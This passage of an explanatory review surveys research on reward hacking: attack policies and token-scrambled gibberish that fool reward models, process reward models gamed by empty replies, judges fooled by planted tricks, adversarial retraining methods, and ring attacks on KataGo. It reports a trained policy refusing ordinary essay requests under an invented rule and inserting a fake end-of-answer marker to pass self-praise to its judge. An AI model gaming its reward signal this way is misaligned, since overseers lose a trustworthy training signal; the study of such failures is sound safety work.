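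The same objective keeps the policy from exploiting any preference both models have learned. If both overrate padding or flattery, the policy loses reward by writing it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models score highly. So their results show that leading reward models have individual blind spots, but not that these are more common than shared biases.

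The team also had two language models judge the attacks. On Llama-Nemotron, where people thought 83% of the attacks had succeeded, DeepSeek R1 put the figure at 71% and Llama 405B at only 24%. The team warns that such judges may be fooled too. Llama 405B comes from the same family as the reward model under attack, so it may have missed some of the same gibberish. Its figure is also lower because it had to prefer the same answer in both orders of presentation. DeepSeek R1 overcounted successes for synonym swaps against Skywork, at 56% compared with 20% for people.

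### A search outside natural language

Bukharin's attack policy began as an ordinary language model, so most of what it wrote was still recognisable language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes a search without that limit. The researchers used a fixed random table to swap each token their attack policy wrote for another before the reward model scored the answer, so a normal sentence reached the reward model as nonsense. They then trained the policy to raise the scores of these scrambled answers.

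Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of +17.48. The policy's scrambled text averaged −18.15 before training and +43.78 afterwards, and all 800 final answers outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One of them responded to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog with a mix of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages.

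Strings of random tokens averaged only −3.42, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text, and training had to find particular patterns. Another version of the attack scrambled the text differently and reached +33.64. When the researchers cut its answers to 1,792 of their 2,048 tokens, the average was about +7, and only the full answers scored above +30. If the reward model favored length or some kind of word in general, the score should rise more gradually. But training had rewarded only full answers, so it did not push shorter versions to score well.

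*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* also reports success against a reward model built on Qwen, a different language model. The nonsense averaged +16.86 or +14.81, depending on how the researchers scrambled it, while GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12. They trained a new policy for each reward model and found different patterns, so the results show that both models have such weaknesses but not that they share the same ones.

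A normally trained policy would be unlikely to write this text, partly because of the KL penalty, which the researchers switched off. Suppose the starting model gave each token of the nonsense a probability of about 1 in 150, or a log-probability of about −5 nats. A policy that always wrote one such answer of 2,048 tokens would then have a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats from the starting model. Even with a small $\beta$ of 0.01, the penalty would be about 100 points, while the nonsense scores only 26 points more than a GPT-5 answer.

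Switching off the penalty would not be enough by itself. At 5 nats per token, the chance of producing even the first ten tokens is about one in $10^{22}$, so training would never reward them. The scrambling solves this problem for the attacker because the policy can easily explore by varying normal sentences, and the reward model receives each variation as new nonsense.

### Reward models that grade reasoning steps

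A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the complete answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied three of these models on contest mathematics. The models learn which steps are sound rather than which answers people like, so they are only a partial guide to preference models. But a program can check whether the final answer is right, which leaves no room for dispute about whether quality improved.

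The team trained a small policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using only the process reward model's scores. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari's team had a language model reword these solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from outside the training set, the starting policy scored 0.246, the trained policy 0.641, and its reworded solutions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the original wording was

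$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% presumably came from features that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of steps or how ambitious they look. Accuracy stayed near zero, so this share did not reflect better mathematics either.

A check on ordinary solutions would have given little warning about style, because rewording them changed a larger Skywork model's scores by an average of only −0.02. In the same check, inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered that model's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen. The larger Skywork model was therefore poor at detecting bad reasoning before anyone optimized against it, which suggests a concept error.

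When trained against the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the team used its lowest step score as the reward. The reply makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. Arguably, the reward model scored this reply correctly, and the mistake was to treat the absence of errors as a solution.

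Tiwari's team also attacked the reward models by using the models' gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to add to faulty solutions. For the small Skywork model, this raised the average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The added tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", so the attack had found a readable shortcut. The attack raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and lowered Qwen's.

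### Why ordinary training starts with what is close by

These results suggest that directed attacks find isolated blind spots and ordinary training finds readable shortcuts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for the second half of this pattern. They studied language models that judge whether a mathematical answer is correct. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so the team multiplied the two rates:

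$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

$N$ is the number of answers in each training step (256 in their experiments), $p$ is the chance that the starting policy writes the trick, and $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts it. If the policy writes a trick 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3 rewarded answers per step. If the judge always accepts a trick but the policy writes it only once in a billion answers, it would first be rewarded after about four million steps.

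Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting policy contained one of these tricks, so Lyu's team fine-tuned it on examples to plant 14 kinds at different rates. In 12 of the 33 main runs with planted tricks, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. No trick spread if its exposure was below 1.9. Without planting, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and the policy did not exploit the judge in three control runs of 300 steps.

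All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and measures its advantage in standard deviations from the group's average. An exploit has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only answer of the eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if it is one of seven accepted. This may also help explain why Tiwari's results were so extreme, since their policy could solve almost none of the contest problems and so produced few good answers that would have lowered the exploits' advantage.

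Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge. On instruction-following tasks, the judge gave a bonus for certain words, a particular format or self-praise. The policy began to exploit the words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The more strongly a feature was associated with successful answers early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it. The odds that an answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high among successful answers as among failures, while for self-praise the ratio was 0.53. The policy never exploited the bias in two of the eight combinations of bias and task, and the team thinks this is because it so rarely produced the rewarded feature.

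Ordinary training therefore tends to start with features that the policy already produces, especially in good answers. A reward model is likely to have learned false signs of quality from such features, because they were common enough in its training data to influence it. But the order in which a policy finds exploits doesn't show how many of each kind there are. A reward model could give high scores to thousands of kinds of nonsense and have only one mild bias towards length, and ordinary training would probably still find the bias first.

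### Directed searches that stay readable

The rule about directed attacks is less reliable, because the result depends on what the search allows. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for biases that a person could describe in words. They used one language model to propose features and others to add each feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. They kept a feature if it raised the reward model's score but made a strong language model judge less likely to choose the answer.

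When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, though the judge chose the altered answer only 16% of the time. This bias may come from annotators who can't check every claim and reward answers that sound well informed. On political questions, the model also gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, which is much harder to trace to anyone's preference. The team warns that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text is so far from what it would normally write.

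Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also kept their search close to normal language. At each step, their program chose only from the words a language model rated most likely, picking those that pushed the score in the wrong direction. This produced fluent answers with misleading scores. Some were good answers with low scores, which ordinary training would rarely reveal because a policy isn't rewarded for writing them.

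The Skywork model thus overrates some nonsense, favours invented detail and responds oddly to spacing. Which of these flaws a researcher reports depends largely on where the search starts and what text it may produce. Searching only for describable biases will turn up only those, and a researcher who searches only nonsense will conclude that the model's mistakes are meaningless.

### When ordinary training goes further

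Ordinary training sometimes goes beyond mild shortcuts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an ordinary training run that "collapsed" when they used a judge with 72 billion parameters. The failure led them to study the short, empty phrases that such judges accept as correct.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave a score immediately showed the usual overoptimization, while those trained against judges that reasoned first kept improving by the gold judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

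The answers were useless. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu's team found the same strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn it about the trick, but it still gave such answers high scores. GPT-4.1, judging a separate creative-writing benchmark, chose this policy's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5.

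Nobody trained this policy to attack, but it found an exploit as damaging as most deliberate attacks. The exploit is readable and follows a short rule, which suggests a concept error. Refusing and citing a policy is the right response to a dangerous request, and the judges may have learned to reward that form without checking whether the request was dangerous. But the policy also inserted a false end-of-answer marker, which could make its self-praise look like part of the judge's instructions. Vulnerability to that marker looks more like a security flaw than a mistaken idea of quality.

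The late jump in scores also fits Lyu's account, because exposure changes as the policy does. A trick that the starting policy almost never writes may become common after hundreds of steps of related changes. Lyu's team planted two tricks in each of four runs, one more common and the other more often accepted by the judge. In three of the runs, the common trick spread first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. Exploits therefore depend more on the judge's weaknesses, and less on the policy's habits, as training continues. Bukharin's overtrained policies ran for only 240 steps on the real reward models, so they may not have had time to find anything worse than quirks.

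### Which errors carry over

Familiar biases recur across reward models much more than Bukharin's attacks do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite years of work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models.

But some deliberate attacks transfer too. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that fool a small judge and that a language model might plausibly write. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the same family gave these strings at least 4 out of 5 in 80.9% of cases, against 37.7% for ordinary bad answers. Unlike Bukharin's search, theirs did not penalise agreement between models and stayed close to ordinary text. Both differences make shared errors easier to find.

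The invented-policy trick shows that shared training can matter too. Liu's small judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team instead trained judges only on the gold judge's scores, policies still exploited them, but the gold judge's score fell. The judges trained on the reasoning had apparently picked up the gold judge's weakness along with it. That doesn't explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI and may have had similar training. Because the trick worked on both, Liu's team discovered it only by reading the answers.

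## Whether adversarial training corrects the concept or patches it

Adversarial training retrains a reward model on exploits with corrected labels. Developers can then test the model on kinds of exploit that were missing from the training data. These should succeed less often than before if the training corrected the model's concept of what people prefer, and about as often if it only patched the exploits it covered.

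The test requires a fresh search for exploits against the retrained model, because replaying old exploits shows only that the model has learned to reject those. The result is also a matter of degree. A model with the right concept can still make stray errors, so the test has to compare how much harder new and old kinds of exploit have each become to find. If the attack view is right, the model has no wrong concept to correct. It needs patches, and it matters whether developers ever finish making them.

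### Two rounds of attack and retraining

Bukharin and colleagues used their attack policy to harden 8-billion-parameter reward models. In each round, they added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, each with an attack answer as the rejected response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

They also trained ordinary policies against the new reward models. These policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard reward model. This result is more informative than the failed attack, because ordinary policies seldom write the kind of text the attack produces. In a version of the experiment with a gold reward model, the policies also showed little of the usual drift towards long answers. So the added pairs gave some protection against exploits unlike those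 they contained.

The reward models don't seem to have learned much more about quality, though. Policies' best gold score rose only slightly. Accuracy on a public benchmark went from 83.29% to 83.99%, with small gains on reasoning and hard chat questions and small losses on easy chat and safety. A better concept of quality would presumably have let policies reach higher gold scores, but these reward models mostly delayed the drop in those scores.

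Policies did best with around 1,000 added attack pairs and worse with more, probably because the attack answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. A third round also brought little gain. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224, mainly because training an attack policy takes as much compute as training an ordinary one.

### Labels without annotators

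Bukharin's team labelled the new pairs without annotators. They kept an attack answer if the target reward model scored it above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and if the weighted gap between the target's score and the checker's was nearly two standard deviations larger than usual. They then paired each kept answer with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better.

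Disagreement predicts quality well only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on attack answers. When the team weighted the target and the checker equally, the share of attack answers that the target overrated and the gold model scored far below ordinary ones fell from 93% to 16%.

The attack misses errors that both reward models share, so these labels cannot correct them. The pairs could reinforce such an error, because the team chose ordinary answers that the target already scored above average. If the target favours length, those answers will tend to be long. In the gold-model experiment this evidently did little harm, since the drift towards length shrank.

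Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, labels each answer by which policy wrote it. Answers from a policy that follows the annotators' preferences count as good, and answers from a policy that follows the reverse of those preferences count as bad. A word-by-word search then steers the first policy toward answers the reward model scores low and the second toward answers it scores high. They did this for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, since earlier work suggested that such pairs influence it most. They kept the new answers that reversed the reward model's ranking and trained a new model on the old and new pairs.

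The researchers tested REFORM on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. To check how easily the reward models could be misled, they had a language model alter the test answers by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, these changes reduced the REFORM models' accuracy less than that of standard ones, though capital letters were a partial exception. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. These are small drops, equivalent to three and nine more mistakes in 512 pairs, respectively.

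Pathmanathan and Huang think that REFORM also removes spurious correlations. They found that the retrained reward model gave fewer very low scores to the answers it ranked lower, and when they read those answers, many seemed to contain the spurious features. A language model also judged policies trained with the retrained reward model to be somewhat less harmful.

This is weak evidence of a corrected concept. REFORM's own generated answers include misspelt, padded and oddly capitalised ones, so the test alterations were not new kinds of exploit. When the team continued training the old reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, close to chance. The model evidently did not learn a general idea of a good answer from these pairs, which were safe to use only when mixed with the original data. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their models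 resist every kind of exploit, and they add that their method finds failures without explaining them.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The answer annotators rejected suggests dirt or cat litter, along with crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction, and the reward model scored it 0.73. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelt refusal, which scored −3.56. Because the normal policy wrote the refusal, REFORM treats it as a good answer with a wrongly low score. Many annotators would dislike it too, and a reward model trained on such pairs might come to favour bad refusals.

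RRM, an approach from 2024, does not search for exploits. According to Bukharin's team, it adds training pairs in which an answer written for the prompt competes with a random answer to another prompt. The answer written for the prompt is labeled the winner, which is almost certainly right because the random answer is off topic. The random answer is also about as likely to be longer as shorter, so length does little to predict the winner. RRM can therefore weaken a false sign of quality that nobody has identified.

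Bukharin's team found RRM a strong competitor, although policies trained with the team's own reward models were more stable. RRM also needs a lot of data. On one of Pathmanathan and Huang's datasets, it used 340,296 pairs, compared with 42,537 in the original dataset and 46,790 for REFORM. RRM's main weakness is that off-topic answers are easy to reject, so a reward model can learn to reject them and still prefer the longer of two answers that both address the question.

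Another proposal is to train a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It comes from the 2025 paper that introduced reWordBench, a benchmark that alters the inputs to reward models by fixed rules. This training doesn't require anyone to judge how good either answer is, but a reward model that overrates an answer will learn to overrate its paraphrase too.

### Exploits left out of the training data

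In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran nearly the test described above. They trained reward models of 3 billion parameters to resist one kind of attack and then tried several others. For most attacks, they took an answer that annotators had rejected and edited it for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the preferred answer. Depending on the attack, the edits were typing errors and misplaced words, word fragments chosen using the reward model's gradients, or plausible word substitutions proposed by a language model. In another attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

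The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of editing steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512 steps. The combined training covered small shifts in the model's internal representation of words and every attack except plausible substitutions.

| Training against | Typing errors | Gradient-chosen edits | Plausible substitutions | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
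| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| The combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

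Training against one attack gave some protection against others. Training against inserted sentences raised the number of steps a typing-error attack needed from 98 to 163, although the two attacks have little in common. But plausible substitutions, which no model had trained against, still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The combined training raised the number of steps they needed from 49 to 83, but nearly tripled the number for the two kinds of edit it covered. Training on paraphrases, which reWordBench had suggested, did little.

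The high success rates overstate the problem a little. Tamber and colleagues gave their attacks a very large budget so they could compare the number of steps. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the edited answer scored higher, even if the substitution happened to correct a false statement.

The combined training modestly improved policies. A language-model judge preferred answers from policies trained against the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and answers from the standard policies in 39.9%, with ties in the rest. At a lower KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Policies trained against a more strongly hardened reward model were equally good, even though that model predicted annotators' choices slightly worse than the standard one. Resistance to strange text therefore seems partly separate from accuracy in predicting what people prefer, and a policy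 benefits from both.

Tamber's attacks mostly disturb the wording of an answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied well-written exploits in *HARVE*. They built 13 kinds of flawed answer, each about as long as the good answer it is compared with. Eight concern law, policy and compliance, and include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and removed caveats. The other five are answers to a slightly different question and polished answers with a flaw.

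The team fine-tuned eight public reward models on a mixture of ordinary comparisons and the professional examples, leaving out the other five kinds. With five ordinary pairs for each professional one, the models chose the good answer about 7 percentage points more often, on average, on the professional kinds where they had made the most errors. On polished but flawed answers, they improved by only about 1 point, and four of the eight did not change.

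One model, RM-Mistral, improved more broadly, but probably because of the additional ordinary comparisons rather than the exploits. With five ordinary pairs for each spoiled one, it improved by 17 points on its worst professional kinds, 10 on off-topic answers and 5 on polished ones. With three ordinary pairs for each spoiled one, it improved almost as much on the professional kinds but got worse on the other two.

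The method that gives *HARVE* its name changes the reward model without any further training. The last step in a reward model computes the score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal state after reading the answer and $w$ is a list of learned weights. For each kind of exploit that fools the model, the team averages the difference in $h$ between the spoiled answers and the good ones. This gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They then subtract from $w$ the part that lies along these directions:

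$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ picks out that part. With $\alpha = 1$, the score ignores the directions altogether. The team chose the value that worked best on a small set of examples, and it was always above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. At $\alpha = 1.25$, a weight of 2 along one of the directions becomes −0.5, so the new score penalises what the old one rewarded. This may work well against spoiled legal answers and still be unfair to a good answer that happens to share their style.

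The edit improved results on the targeted kinds by about 21 points on average, much more than fine-tuning did. It also improved results on off-topic answers by about 6 points, but worsened them on polished answers by about 1 point. Polished answers apparently exploit something else in the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking involves several directions at once, which suggests that a reward model can have several separate faults and that repairing some will leave others in place.

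Training a detector while leaving the reward model's score alone transfers better. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one policy searches for exploits while an "auditor" learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal state. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. This suggests that exploits from different domains leave similar traces inside the network, and that the reward model holds information about them that its score does not use. The attacks also transferred, as a policy that had learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for it.

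### Hardened Go programs

Go allows a cleaner test than language because developers never have to guess the right label. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences against the ring attack on KataGo and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions taken from the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng's team trained an adversary further against the December 2023 version, the adversary won 65% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. The developer added positions from this attack too, and another adversary then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 steps per move.

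Both new adversaries still used a ring, and the second one's was larger and more oblong. The team also found an attack with no ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, and did less well when KataGo searched further. Training the adversary took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

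For the second defence, the team alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. With moderate search, each new version won more than 95% of games against the adversary used in its training. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last version at 65,536 steps of search. The team then started a new adversary from an early stage of training, before it had learned the ring attack. With less than 5% of the compute that had gone into KataGo, this adversary learned its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096.

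The third defence was a different type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it hard to judge a large ring. Tseng's team trained a strong program that used a transformer instead, the type of network behind most language models. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps, again with a ring.

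KataGo's training thus produced narrow patches. A corrected concept of a safe group would have covered every ring. A person who has learned to defend against one of these attacks can defend against the others, because the right move hardly depends on the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. KataGo trained on huge numbers of examples and still did not generalize from one variation to another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause may be self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

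The same results also give some reason for hope, because the later versions were harder to beat, especially with more search. Defending against any one known attack took relatively little compute; over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. The team thinks a large enough collection of attacks might yet make a Go program secure, if researchers could find varied attacks with less compute.

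Bukharin's team stopped when their own attack failed. The Go results suggest that they should also have tried a new attacker with a different starting point. The token-scrambling attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* would suit this because it needs only the target's scores and doesn't depend on disagreement with a checker. If that attack needed far more training to defeat Bukharin's retrained models than to defeat standard ones, that would be good evidence that the two rounds of adversarial training had fixed more than the weaknesses they found.

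### The argument over squiggles

The best evidence that adversarial training can correct a concept comes from image recognition. Zack M. Davis makes the case in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, where the "squiggles" are places where a network's boundary between two categories departs from the one people would draw. The question is whether training can remove them, or whether removing some always leaves others for a stronger search to find.

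Davis describes a standard form of adversarial training from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which looks for network parameters $\theta$ that do well even on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. At each step, the program searches for the change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. When Madry's team trained a network this way on handwritten digits, the changes needed to fool it started to make sense to people. To turn a 9 into a 7 or a 4, for example, the search erased part of the loop.

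Davis was more impressed by a later experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained networks to resist changes of up to size 10, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130, and then searched for changes of up to size 30 that altered the networks' answers. The networks had come close enough to human perception that the same changes also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 did not. Davis took this as a sign that the squiggles may be removable, though he said he was not an expert and noted that Madry's networks remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

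He presents the result as evidence on a disagreement from 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained in the usual way would keep squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human comparisons, thought it more likely that adversarial training would make a large enough network robust, given enough data.

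One reader replied to Davis that adversarial training makes networks pay less attention to particular features without fixing the underlying problem, which is that they rely too heavily on fine detail and give confident answers even when the detail contradicts the overall shape. Another reader responded that larger networks had turned out not to favour fine detail in this way, so scale may fix some faults that adversarial training does not.

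The first reader's other objection is harder to answer, and it applies directly to reward models. In Madry's formula, the label $y$ stays the same when the image changes. That is safe for a photograph, because a dog with slightly different pixels is still a dog, but not for text, where adding the word "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice. Davis's larger concern was an AI that searches for actions that look good. Such a search could end in situations unlike anything anyone has labelled, where the program has no nearby example to copy a label from.

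Developers could ask people to label each strange case, but the reader pointed out that this would be slow and expensive, and that people may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs too. The experiment Davis admired supports the second objection, because its robust networks still made mistakes under attack and people made the same ones. An equally robust reward model would no longer give gibberish high scores, but a policy could still raise its score with answers that fool the annotators.
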